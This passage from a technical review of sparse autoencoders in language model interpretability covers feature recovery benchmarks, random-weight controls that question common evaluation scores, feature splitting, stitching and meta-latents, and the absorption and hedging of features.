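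The n rows of such a table are all independent. But every reading is a weighted sum of just m numbers, so at most m rows can be independent. This is a contradiction, so no choice of encoder weights works. Adding offsets doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the part of each reading that depends on the input.

The theorem requires exact values for every allowed combination and does not give the size of the error. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier results in which a one-step encoder identifies the active features on most random inputs, provided its weights start near the true dictionary. The errors can also be modest. In the earlier example with a million features and a hundred active, interference was about 0.16 against a signal of 1. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly quadratically with the number of active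 features for a purely linear readout of every combination, but nearly linearly for sparse optimisation.

O'Neill and colleagues wanted to measure the gap separately from any failure to learn the dictionary, so they first trained encoders directly on the true feature values. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached a correlation with the true values about 0.1 higher than the one-step encoder's. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

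They then fixed the decoder to the true dictionary and trained only the encoder. The encoder with a hidden layer again did nearly 10% better. The best results came from starting with the one-step encoder's values and optimising them separately for each input. Better inference also seemed to help in learning the directions. When each method had to learn the dictionary as well, the hidden-layer encoder and iterative sparse coding both matched the true directions about 10% better than the ordinary autoencoder.

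These results are good evidence for using stronger encoders when the dictionary has room for every feature. They are a less reliable guide to language models, where the dictionary is probably too small to hold every feature.

### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on a larger scale, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the average number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

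The comparison covered TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent readings across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs the activation several times, using successively larger portions of its dictionary, which pushes general features into the first portion.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were far more common than others, as researchers expect in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%.

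The feature frequencies help explain the second result. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a range of about 3 in a million inputs to about 6 in a hundred. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature occurrences. The features that the dictionary missed were almost all rare, so it could explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

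The equal-frequency result is harder to attribute to the data, because TopK's success shows that the directions were recoverable. The data were still demanding. By the compressed sensing formula, 20 active features out of 3,200 require about 101 dimensions, and interference would be nearly half the size of the signal. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

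The *SynthSAEBench* test is easier in some ways and more realistic in others. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. The standard dictionary has only 4,096 latents because *SynthSAEBench* assumes that dictionaries for language models are always too small to hold all of the model's features.

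No design recovered the features perfectly, even though every feature was a direction by construction. Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best in both direction and activity, despite poor reconstruction, but their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the same activations with the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders did not extract. Part of the shortfall may come from the small dictionary, which encourages latents to mix features.

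The benchmark also complicates the argument for stronger encoders. Its matching pursuit autoencoder chooses latents one at a time, each time picking the one whose direction best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting that part. This design explained more variance than any other, but its latents matched the features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, it reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it was using accidental overlaps between features to fit the data.

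Dictionary size may explain the contrast with O'Neill and colleagues' results. In their main tests, the dictionary had enough latents for every feature, so better inference could lead to the right answer. In *SynthSAEBench*, three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and a flexible encoder can combine the wrong latents to approximate those features.

Rankings of designs also vary between experiments. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, TopK matched the features best and Matryoshka worst. They used different training settings and a different score, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to think any one design is generally best at recovery.

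### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a dictionary could score if its directions were learned little or not at all. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of the small language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had a fixed random decoder. The second could adjust its decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder and learned only its thresholds and decoder.

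They scored each version on single-latent probing, which tests how accurately the best latent detects a given concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. They also tried causal editing, in which they copied latent values from one input to another to change a fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language it thinks Parisians speak. The results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds with an L0 of 160, were:

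| Version | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an automated interpretability test, the autoencoder whose decoder was kept close to its initial values scored 0.88, while the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls "match" trained autoencoders, and that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that a dictionary has found real features.

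"Match" is too strong a word, because their comparison takes the best control for each measure, and no single control comes close on all of them. Across all models, layers and designs, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The controls were also partly trainable. Interpretability tests depend mainly on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three controls had a fully trainable encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

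A direction held near its random start can also still align partly with a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has essentially no chance of giving any latent a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature that training favours. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that reachable similarity to about 0.31. With the tighter limit, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the scores depend little on how well the directions can align with features.

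The controls undermine the common inference that a probing score such as 0.72 is due entirely to learned features, because some of 73,728 random latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Latents from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, and in others they replaced all except the token embeddings. They also tested the models before any training. They trained TopK autoencoders on each version.

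For the interpretability score, a language model read an explanation of a latent and passages with some tokens marked, then judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active. Latents from the random versions of the largest model scored about as well as those from the trained version, but training gave a clearer advantage in the smallest model. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

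The noise control suggests that the high scores come from latents that respond to single words, like those in the shuffled model that Bricken and colleagues tested. In an ordinary random model, each word always enters as the same vector, and random layers don't erase the differences between words.

Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low. The average interpretability score did not show this difference between the trained and random dictionaries. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models.

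An earlier comparison using board games had a different result. The moves of a chess game determine the position, so researchers can check whether a latent corresponds to a property such as a knight on f3. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues ran tests of this kind on chess and Othello in 2024. According to Heap and colleagues, those tests found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights.

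Heap and colleagues think that language may be a special case, because rare words are both sparse and meaningful before any network processes them. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse. A board position depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that recognises only the latest move can't identify it. This makes board games a better test of learned computation than language. But people still chose the concepts that the latents are tested against, and the network may represent the board in other terms.

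### Testing the scores against known features

A score might fail to separate trained from random dictionaries because it measures the wrong thing or because it isn't sensitive enough. To investigate this, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin co-wrote, to compare several common scores with the true quality of 35 trained dictionaries.

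Probing with a single latent was a fairly good test of recovery. For features common enough to have their own latent, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the match in direction was 0.70. For rarer features, which the dictionaries were too small to include, it was close to zero, as it should be. But when the probe could use 16 latents, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, even though the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore be almost perfectly accurate when the dictionary still matches the true directions poorly, which helps explain how random controls can do so well.

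Another score, spurious correlation removal, did much worse. Researchers deliberately bias a classifier, for example to classify all doctors as men, then delete latents to remove the bias and measure how much of it disappears. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, with a perfect encoder, but 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries scored higher. On Gemma 2 2B, two of four autoencoders scored worse as training went on.

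Chanin could not test automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because the first needs real text and the second needs a real language model. The autoencoders with nearly random decoders came closest to the fully trained ones on these same two measures.

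## Feature splitting and the discovery of new features

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations as a smaller one, some of the extra latents respond to things for which the smaller dictionary had no latent, which counts as discovery. Others divide up what the smaller dictionary already covered. For instance, separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on may replace a single latent for days of the week. Researchers call this feature splitting, although strictly it is the latent that splits. It is harder to establish whether the network has a separate feature for each of the narrower latents.

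### Why splitting lowers the loss

Suppose a concept has two sub-concepts that never occur together, and the network's activations for them are p + d and p − d, where p is the shared part and d, which is perpendicular to p, distinguishes them. A single latent along p reconstructs only the shared part and leaves a squared error of |d|² on every input, while two latents, along p + d and p − d, leave no error. Only one latent is active at a time in either dictionary, so L0 is the same.

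With an L1 penalty, the split dictionary still has the lower loss, even after allowing for shrinkage, as long as the penalty is weak enough for the broad latent to be active. Before shrinkage, splitting raises the latent's value from |p| to √(|p|² + |d|²), because the latent now covers the whole activation. If |p| = 1 and |d| = 0.3, the value rises by about 4%, while the squared error falls from 0.09 to zero.

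A dictionary could also keep the latent along p and add latents along d and −d. This removes the error too, but two latents must be active on each input, and their values add up to 1.3, compared with 1.04 for splitting. Splitting therefore gives a lower loss even if the network itself treats p and d as separate features.

Splitting also uses latents that could represent new features. If the concept above occurs on 1% of tokens, splitting its latent takes one extra latent and lowers the average squared error by 0.0009. Using that extra latent for a missing feature, with strength 1 and present on 0.05% of tokens, would lower the error by only 0.0005. A dictionary can therefore divide common concepts very finely while still lacking rare ones.

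*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a more general result for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. A latent that is active on all base64 text can't coexist with one for digits in base64 text, because the digit latent would be active only when the general one was. Either the general latent disappears, or it is inactive on the cases the specific latent covers, which is known as absorption. A missing general latent is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general feature.

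Dorrell also works out that if the dictionary can grow without limit, the latents keep getting narrower until there is one for each ray in the data, meaning each distinct direction in which an activation points.

### Splitting and discovery in trained dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, one of the three responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. The third latent seemed arbitrary until they noticed its strong response to a token that decodes to six spaces.

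The letter and digit latents affect prediction differently because the tokeniser normally merges neighbouring digits into one token. A single-digit token is therefore unlikely to come before another digit, so the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less than the letter latent does.

Splitting also explained some odd latents in the small dictionaries. One was active whenever the letter P was a separate token at the start of a word. Representing this in the MLP layer would add little, because the model can already base predictions on the current token without that layer. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for P in different contexts, each with its own effect on the predicted next token. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the".

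The narrower latents in larger dictionaries don't always come from splitting a single broader latent. The 512-latent dictionary had three latents for technical writing. Larger dictionaries had separate latents for particular subjects and for "the" and "a", but some of the new latents combined parts of several old ones.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found both splitting and discovery in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer and looked for latents with similar decoder directions. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

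These sizes overstate the growth, because about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, leaving roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million living ones. The number of San Francisco latents grew at about the same rate as the number of living latents, though one chosen example can't establish a trend.

In the same region, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes. The 1-million-latent dictionary had no counterpart there, and none of its nearest latents seemed related. One would expect this pattern if the larger dictionaries had discovered new features, but it does not prove that the smaller one lost all information about earthquakes, since several latents can together identify something that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York State would be enough to identify New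 York City.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Judging by eye which latents are new is impractical when there are thousands of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a test called stitching, which adds the contribution of a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measures the change in error. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller dictionary missed. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary was probably already reconstructing that part of the activation, and the sum now includes it twice.

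They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the project, give the full counts for the two smallest, which had 768 and 1,536 latents. They sorted the latents of the larger dictionary by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller one:

| Highest similarity | Number of latents | Error fell | Error rose |
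|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, was active on words like "suggest" and "note". On inputs where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

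Adding all 657 novel latents lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement, although adding them also raised L0. Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues used them to replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary, which usually lowered L0. By alternating additions and replacements, they could gradually expand the dictionary from 768 latents to 12,288.

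Differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, so only 6% would have counted as novel, compared with 43% in the table.

The boundary between the two groups is less secure. In the example with p and d, each narrow latent has a cosine similarity to the broad one of

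|p| / √(|p|² + |d|²)

This drops below 0.7 once d is slightly longer than p. The test would then label both narrow latents novel, even though the broad latent was already active on all their inputs. Some of the 657 may well be splits of this kind. Leask and colleagues had to lower the cut-off to 0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities form a continuous range, so any cut-off is partly a matter of convenience.

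Bussmann and Leask also tried to build a better dictionary by collecting only the novel latents from dictionaries of successive sizes and retraining the decoder. This stitched dictionary, with about 40,000 latents, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But the comparison favors the stitched dictionaries because they use many more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, while the ordinary dictionary with 12,288 had an L0 of 44.

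### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, which would happen if the larger dictionaries combined concepts but not if they only split them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. The nine latents add no information, but they give a sparser description.

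To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

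In a broader test, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the matching latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so even a vague description would often have been enough.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary small dictionaries. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from a small dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Many directions in a large dictionary are therefore roughly sums of directions in a small one.

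In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and Patrick Leask used the method to study how one latent split. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, one latent responded to the word "talk" and had a single meta-latent, for speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it split into seven latents. One of them still had only the speaking meta-latent, so a broad latent can survive alongside narrower ones. Others had a second meta-latent as well. For example, the latent for "talk" as a noun also had one for verbs used as nouns. In the terms used above, p was speaking, and d was a grammatical property that other words share.

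The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Like the first, it is trained to produce sparse descriptions, so it may also combine features. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask do not claim that meta-latents are the network's basic units. They suspect that the result for "talk" was neat partly because they trained that meta-autoencoder on eight dictionaries at once, and directions for broad latents recur across those dictionaries.

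### A decomposition that stops growing

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid splitting by decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how much of the direction v is present in its input and writes a corresponding multiple of u to the output. Training optimizes the subcomponents so that only a few matter on any given input. The network's output must stay nearly the same when the others are partly or wholly removed in any combination, even one chosen to change the output as much as possible.

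The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The main run allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and other runs allowed for half, twice and four times as many. In each run, only 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were alive, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so the extra capacity went unused.

Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. In the transcoders trained for comparison with the weight decomposition, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents increased the number of living latents almost in proportion. For 57% of the living latents in the smaller transcoder that worked on one layer at a time, the larger one had more than one latent with a similar decoder direction. The equivalent figure for the weight decomposition, between its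 smallest and largest runs, was 2.7%.

The difference comes from how each method treats unneeded components. A dictionary can represent p + d with one latent and p − d with another because the encoder switches off whichever one is wrong for the input. In the weight decomposition, an unneeded subcomponent may be left on. If one operation were split into many narrow versions, leaving several of them on would make the output too large and turn it in the wrong direction. Splitting therefore raises the decomposition's loss, although it lowers a transcoder's.

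Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders were splitting features "rather than discovering genuinely new ones". Their matching test is better evidence that splitting occurred than that no new features were found. It counts latents in the small transcoder that have several relatives in the large one, but it does not measure what share of the large transcoder's latents came from splits, and some of the rest may be new features.

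The flat count also probably doesn't mean that the extra latents are artefacts, because the two methods count different things. Some of the model's weight matrices map 768-dimensional vectors to 768-dimensional vectors. Any such matrix can be written with at most 768 subcomponents, even if the vectors passing through it carry many thousands of features in superposition, so a small number of subcomponents can act on a much larger number of features.

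Even when the count was stable, the subcomponents themselves differed between runs with different seeds. The average similarity between the best-matching directions was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition.

The result weakens the inference that the growth in living latents is a count of features hidden in the network, because another description of the same small model performs comparably without growing. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same flat pattern in toy models with known mechanisms, but nobody has yet shown it in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

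### Finer structure or finer approximation

Splitting requires some real variation in the activations, because without it a second latent would bring no benefit. Researchers disagree about what this variation represents.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that a dictionary of unlimited size would find. Many of these features would lie close together because they have similar effects on the output, and a small dictionary would represent each cluster with one latent. On this view, splitting gradually uncovers structure already in the network.

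A general latent for "the" in mathematical writing made the network more likely to predict words like "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower latent for machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". These differences support the idea that the network uses the distinctions between the latents.

But the same predictions would follow if the network had one feature for "the" and others for the subject. Because effects on this model's output are almost linear, p + d has roughly the effect of p plus the effect of d. The comparison is good evidence that d matters in the network, but it gives little reason to think that p + d is a separate feature.

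Splitting can also occur when there are no further features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, one for each feature. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. The extra latents only approximated the scatter of points within each cloud.

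Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something. A binary property of the names' positions was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. This suggests that splitting does not always reveal finer concepts, since finer concepts should have made these sets easier to interpret.

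The number of features does not always keep growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries on small networks whose task limited the number of meaningful features. With a moderate or strong L1 penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the layer. With a very weak penalty, it kept rising. A similar plateau in a language model would be useful evidence, but the true number of features there is unknown, and a strong penalty may also suppress real features.

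Continuous features make it harder to choose between the two readings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses "tiling" to describe latents that each cover a small part of a curve or surface. On a circle, with one latent active at a time, four evenly spaced latents leave a worst-case squared error of half the activation's squared length. With 40 latents, this falls to about 0.6%, and it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. Each latent responds to a real range of values, even though the circle is a single feature.

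The days of the week are a simpler case because there are only seven positions to cover. In discussing their stitching results, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 became separate latents for individual days in the dictionary of 49,152. The original latent's direction was close to the average of the new latents' directions, as it would be if p were "day of the week" and each day added its own d. The larger dictionary also contained latents that covered several days.

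Training larger dictionaries is unlikely to settle which reading is right in a given case, since the loss can fall under both. Experiments that change part of a latent's direction and observe the network's behavior are more informative. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask tried this informally with three cities in GPT-2 small. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent swaps one city for the other. They could instead edit meta-latents to shift the model towards French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, while keeping the city in Japan. For these cities at least, the network responded to the parts of a latent separately.

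## Absorption and hedging

A latent can have an obvious interpretation and still represent its concept poorly. It may respond to most words that begin with S but miss a few, which researchers call absorption. Or it may respond to the right words while its direction also contains part of a related feature, which they call hedging. Absorption tends to increase as the dictionary grows, while hedging tends to decrease, so changing the dictionary size mostly trades one error for the other.

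### Why a latent skips some of its cases

Suppose a child feature occurs only with a parent feature, as "the word is *short*" occurs only with "the word starts with S". Both have strength 1 when present, and their directions, w₁ for the parent and w₂ for the child, are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is w₁ when only the parent is present and w₁ + w₂ when both are.

A faithful dictionary has one latent along w₁ and another along w₂. On child inputs both have a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. An alternative dictionary keeps the latent along w₁ but replaces the other with one along the combined direction, (w₁ + w₂)/√2. This combined latent can reconstruct child inputs by itself with a value of √2, which lowers the L1 penalty to 1.41. The parent latent must be zero on those inputs, because the reconstruction would otherwise contain w₁ twice.

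An ordinary one-step encoder can produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder weights are w₁ − w₂, its activation is 1 when the parent feature appears alone and 0 when the child feature is also present. Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every input exactly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which is lower for the dictionary whose parent latent is inactive when the child feature is present.

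Training can also get there in small steps. If the child latent points along w₂ + δw₁, scaled to length 1, the parent latent only has to supply the remaining 1 − δ, and the L1 cost on child inputs is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so even a slight overlap reduces it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the problem, proves a version in which the combined direction can be longer than 1 and the value falls to 1.

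They also produced absorption in a small experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then changed one feature (the child), present on 5% of inputs, so that it occurred only with another (the parent), present on 25%. The parent's latent kept the correct direction but did not activate whenever the child was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the parent feature's occurrences, giving a recall of 0.8 with perfect precision.

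When the parent feature's strength varied, absorption was only partial, because a single combined latent can't represent a changing ratio between the two features. The parent latent activated weakly to make up the difference, for example at 0.22 where a faithful latent would have been at 1. It was inactive again when the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75.

Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent absorption. When the number of active latents is fixed instead, absorption frees one of them on every child input, and the autoencoder can use it to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with BatchTopK.

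Despite absorption, the reconstruction still contains the parent feature w₁ on every input. But anyone who uses a single latent to detect a concept will miss cases without any sign that something is wrong. A larger dictionary has more latents for specific things, and each of them can activate in place of a more general latent on some inputs.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in Gemma 2 2B by testing whether latents track the first letter of a word. The correct answer is always known, and the model is good at identifying first letters even though it receives the words as whole tokens.

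They gave the model a few solved examples followed by a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at the word itself. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, for each letter. For each probe, they looked for the latent with the most similar encoder direction. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind has published for this model.

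Most letters had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but in every dictionary these latents classified first letters less well than the probes did. An example from layer 3 shows why. A latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short"; a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but its value was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

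To check whether the model was using this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the S direction from the latent's contribution, zeroing the rest had no significant effect.

Counting such cases across a whole dictionary requires separating absorption from ordinary splitting. Some dictionaries had one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l, which is harmless if the two cover the letter between them. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, for as long as each addition raised the F1 by more than 0.03. The latents selected in this way are the letter's main latents. A word then counts as absorbed if it meets three conditions:

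- The probe classifies the word correctly, but all the main latents are silent.
- Zeroing one particular latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter by at least 1 more than zeroing any other. The score is the letter's logit, its value before conversion to a probability, minus the average logit of the other letters.
- That latent's direction has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe.

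The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Every dictionary tested had some absorption, including L1 and TopK dictionaries trained for the study on two other small models. Among the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the absorption rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher when L0 was low. Both trends fit the calculation above, since larger dictionaries have more specific latents and a lower L0 makes it more valuable to activate one fewer latent.

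The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active and words where several latents share the parent's direction. The metric also can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changes at the word's own position no longer have much effect.

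### Later measurements of absorption

Later studies mostly used a revised version of this test and found that the rate varies widely. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, measured 0.19 for a dictionary of the same design and size, trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and the same text dataset, but with an L0 of 100. Some training settings also differed, but one would expect a higher L0 to lower the rate.

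More training does not seem to help. When Jin and colleagues doubled the training data to a billion tokens, the rate for BatchTopK was 0.21, compared with an average of 0.19 over five runs on the original amount.

A broader comparison found the same effect of dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues applied a set of tests called SAEBench to more than 200 dictionaries. According to a summary by Shi and colleagues, increasing the size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for all seven designs but worsened absorption for all except Matryoshka.

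The rate also depends on the language model. With BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 20, Jin and colleagues measured 0.15 for Llama-3-8B but less than 0.01 for Qwen3-8B. They do not explain the difference. All these rates concern first letters, so they are weak evidence of how often latents for more abstract concepts have gaps.

Absorption also occurs outside spelling. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

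Some papers use "absorption" differently. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it for cases where a dictionary represents a group of related concepts by one shared direction and has no separate latents for its members. This is closer to a broad latent that has not yet split.

### Why a latent mixes features

Hedging occurs when the dictionary has no separate latent for the child. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent for both the parent and child from before, and the child is present in half of the cases where the parent is. For simplicity, let the latent contribute the same vector whenever the parent is present.

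If that vector is w₁, the squared error is 0 when the parent is alone and 1 when the child is there too, an average of 0.5. The vector with the lowest average error is w₁ + 0.5w₂. It is off by half of w₂ in both cases, so the squared error is always 0.25. Mixing the features therefore halves the average error, but the latent adds some of the child's direction even when the child is absent.

A real latent can also have different values on the two kinds of input. The best mixture is then w₁ + 0.62w₂, and the average error falls to 0.19.

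Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained autoencoders with a single latent on data of this kind, with the child present in a fifth of the parent's cases. The same calculation gives w₁ + 0.24w₂ here, and the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's.

A stronger sparsity penalty did not solve the problem. The latent is active on the same inputs whether or not it contains some of w₂, so the penalty does little to remove the child's direction. Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, hedging comes from the reconstruction error.

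Hedging also doesn't require one feature to depend entirely on the other. Chanin and colleagues tried several relationships between the two:

- When feature 2 was more common alongside feature 1 but also occurred alone, the latent mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty. A strong penalty prevented this, because a mixed latent would also be active when feature 2 occurred alone.
- When feature 2 was less common alongside feature 1, the latent contained a negative amount of w₂, and a stronger penalty made no difference.
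- When the features were independent, the latent was clean. The average contribution of feature 2 was the same with or without feature 1, so the decoder's constant vector b could represent it.

With two latents, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly in the two correlated cases. In the parent-and-child case, a second latent leads to absorption instead. A single latent for the parent responds to every input that contains the parent feature, but its direction is wrong. Adding a latent for the child corrects the direction but makes the parent latent miss some of those inputs.

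### Hedging in language models

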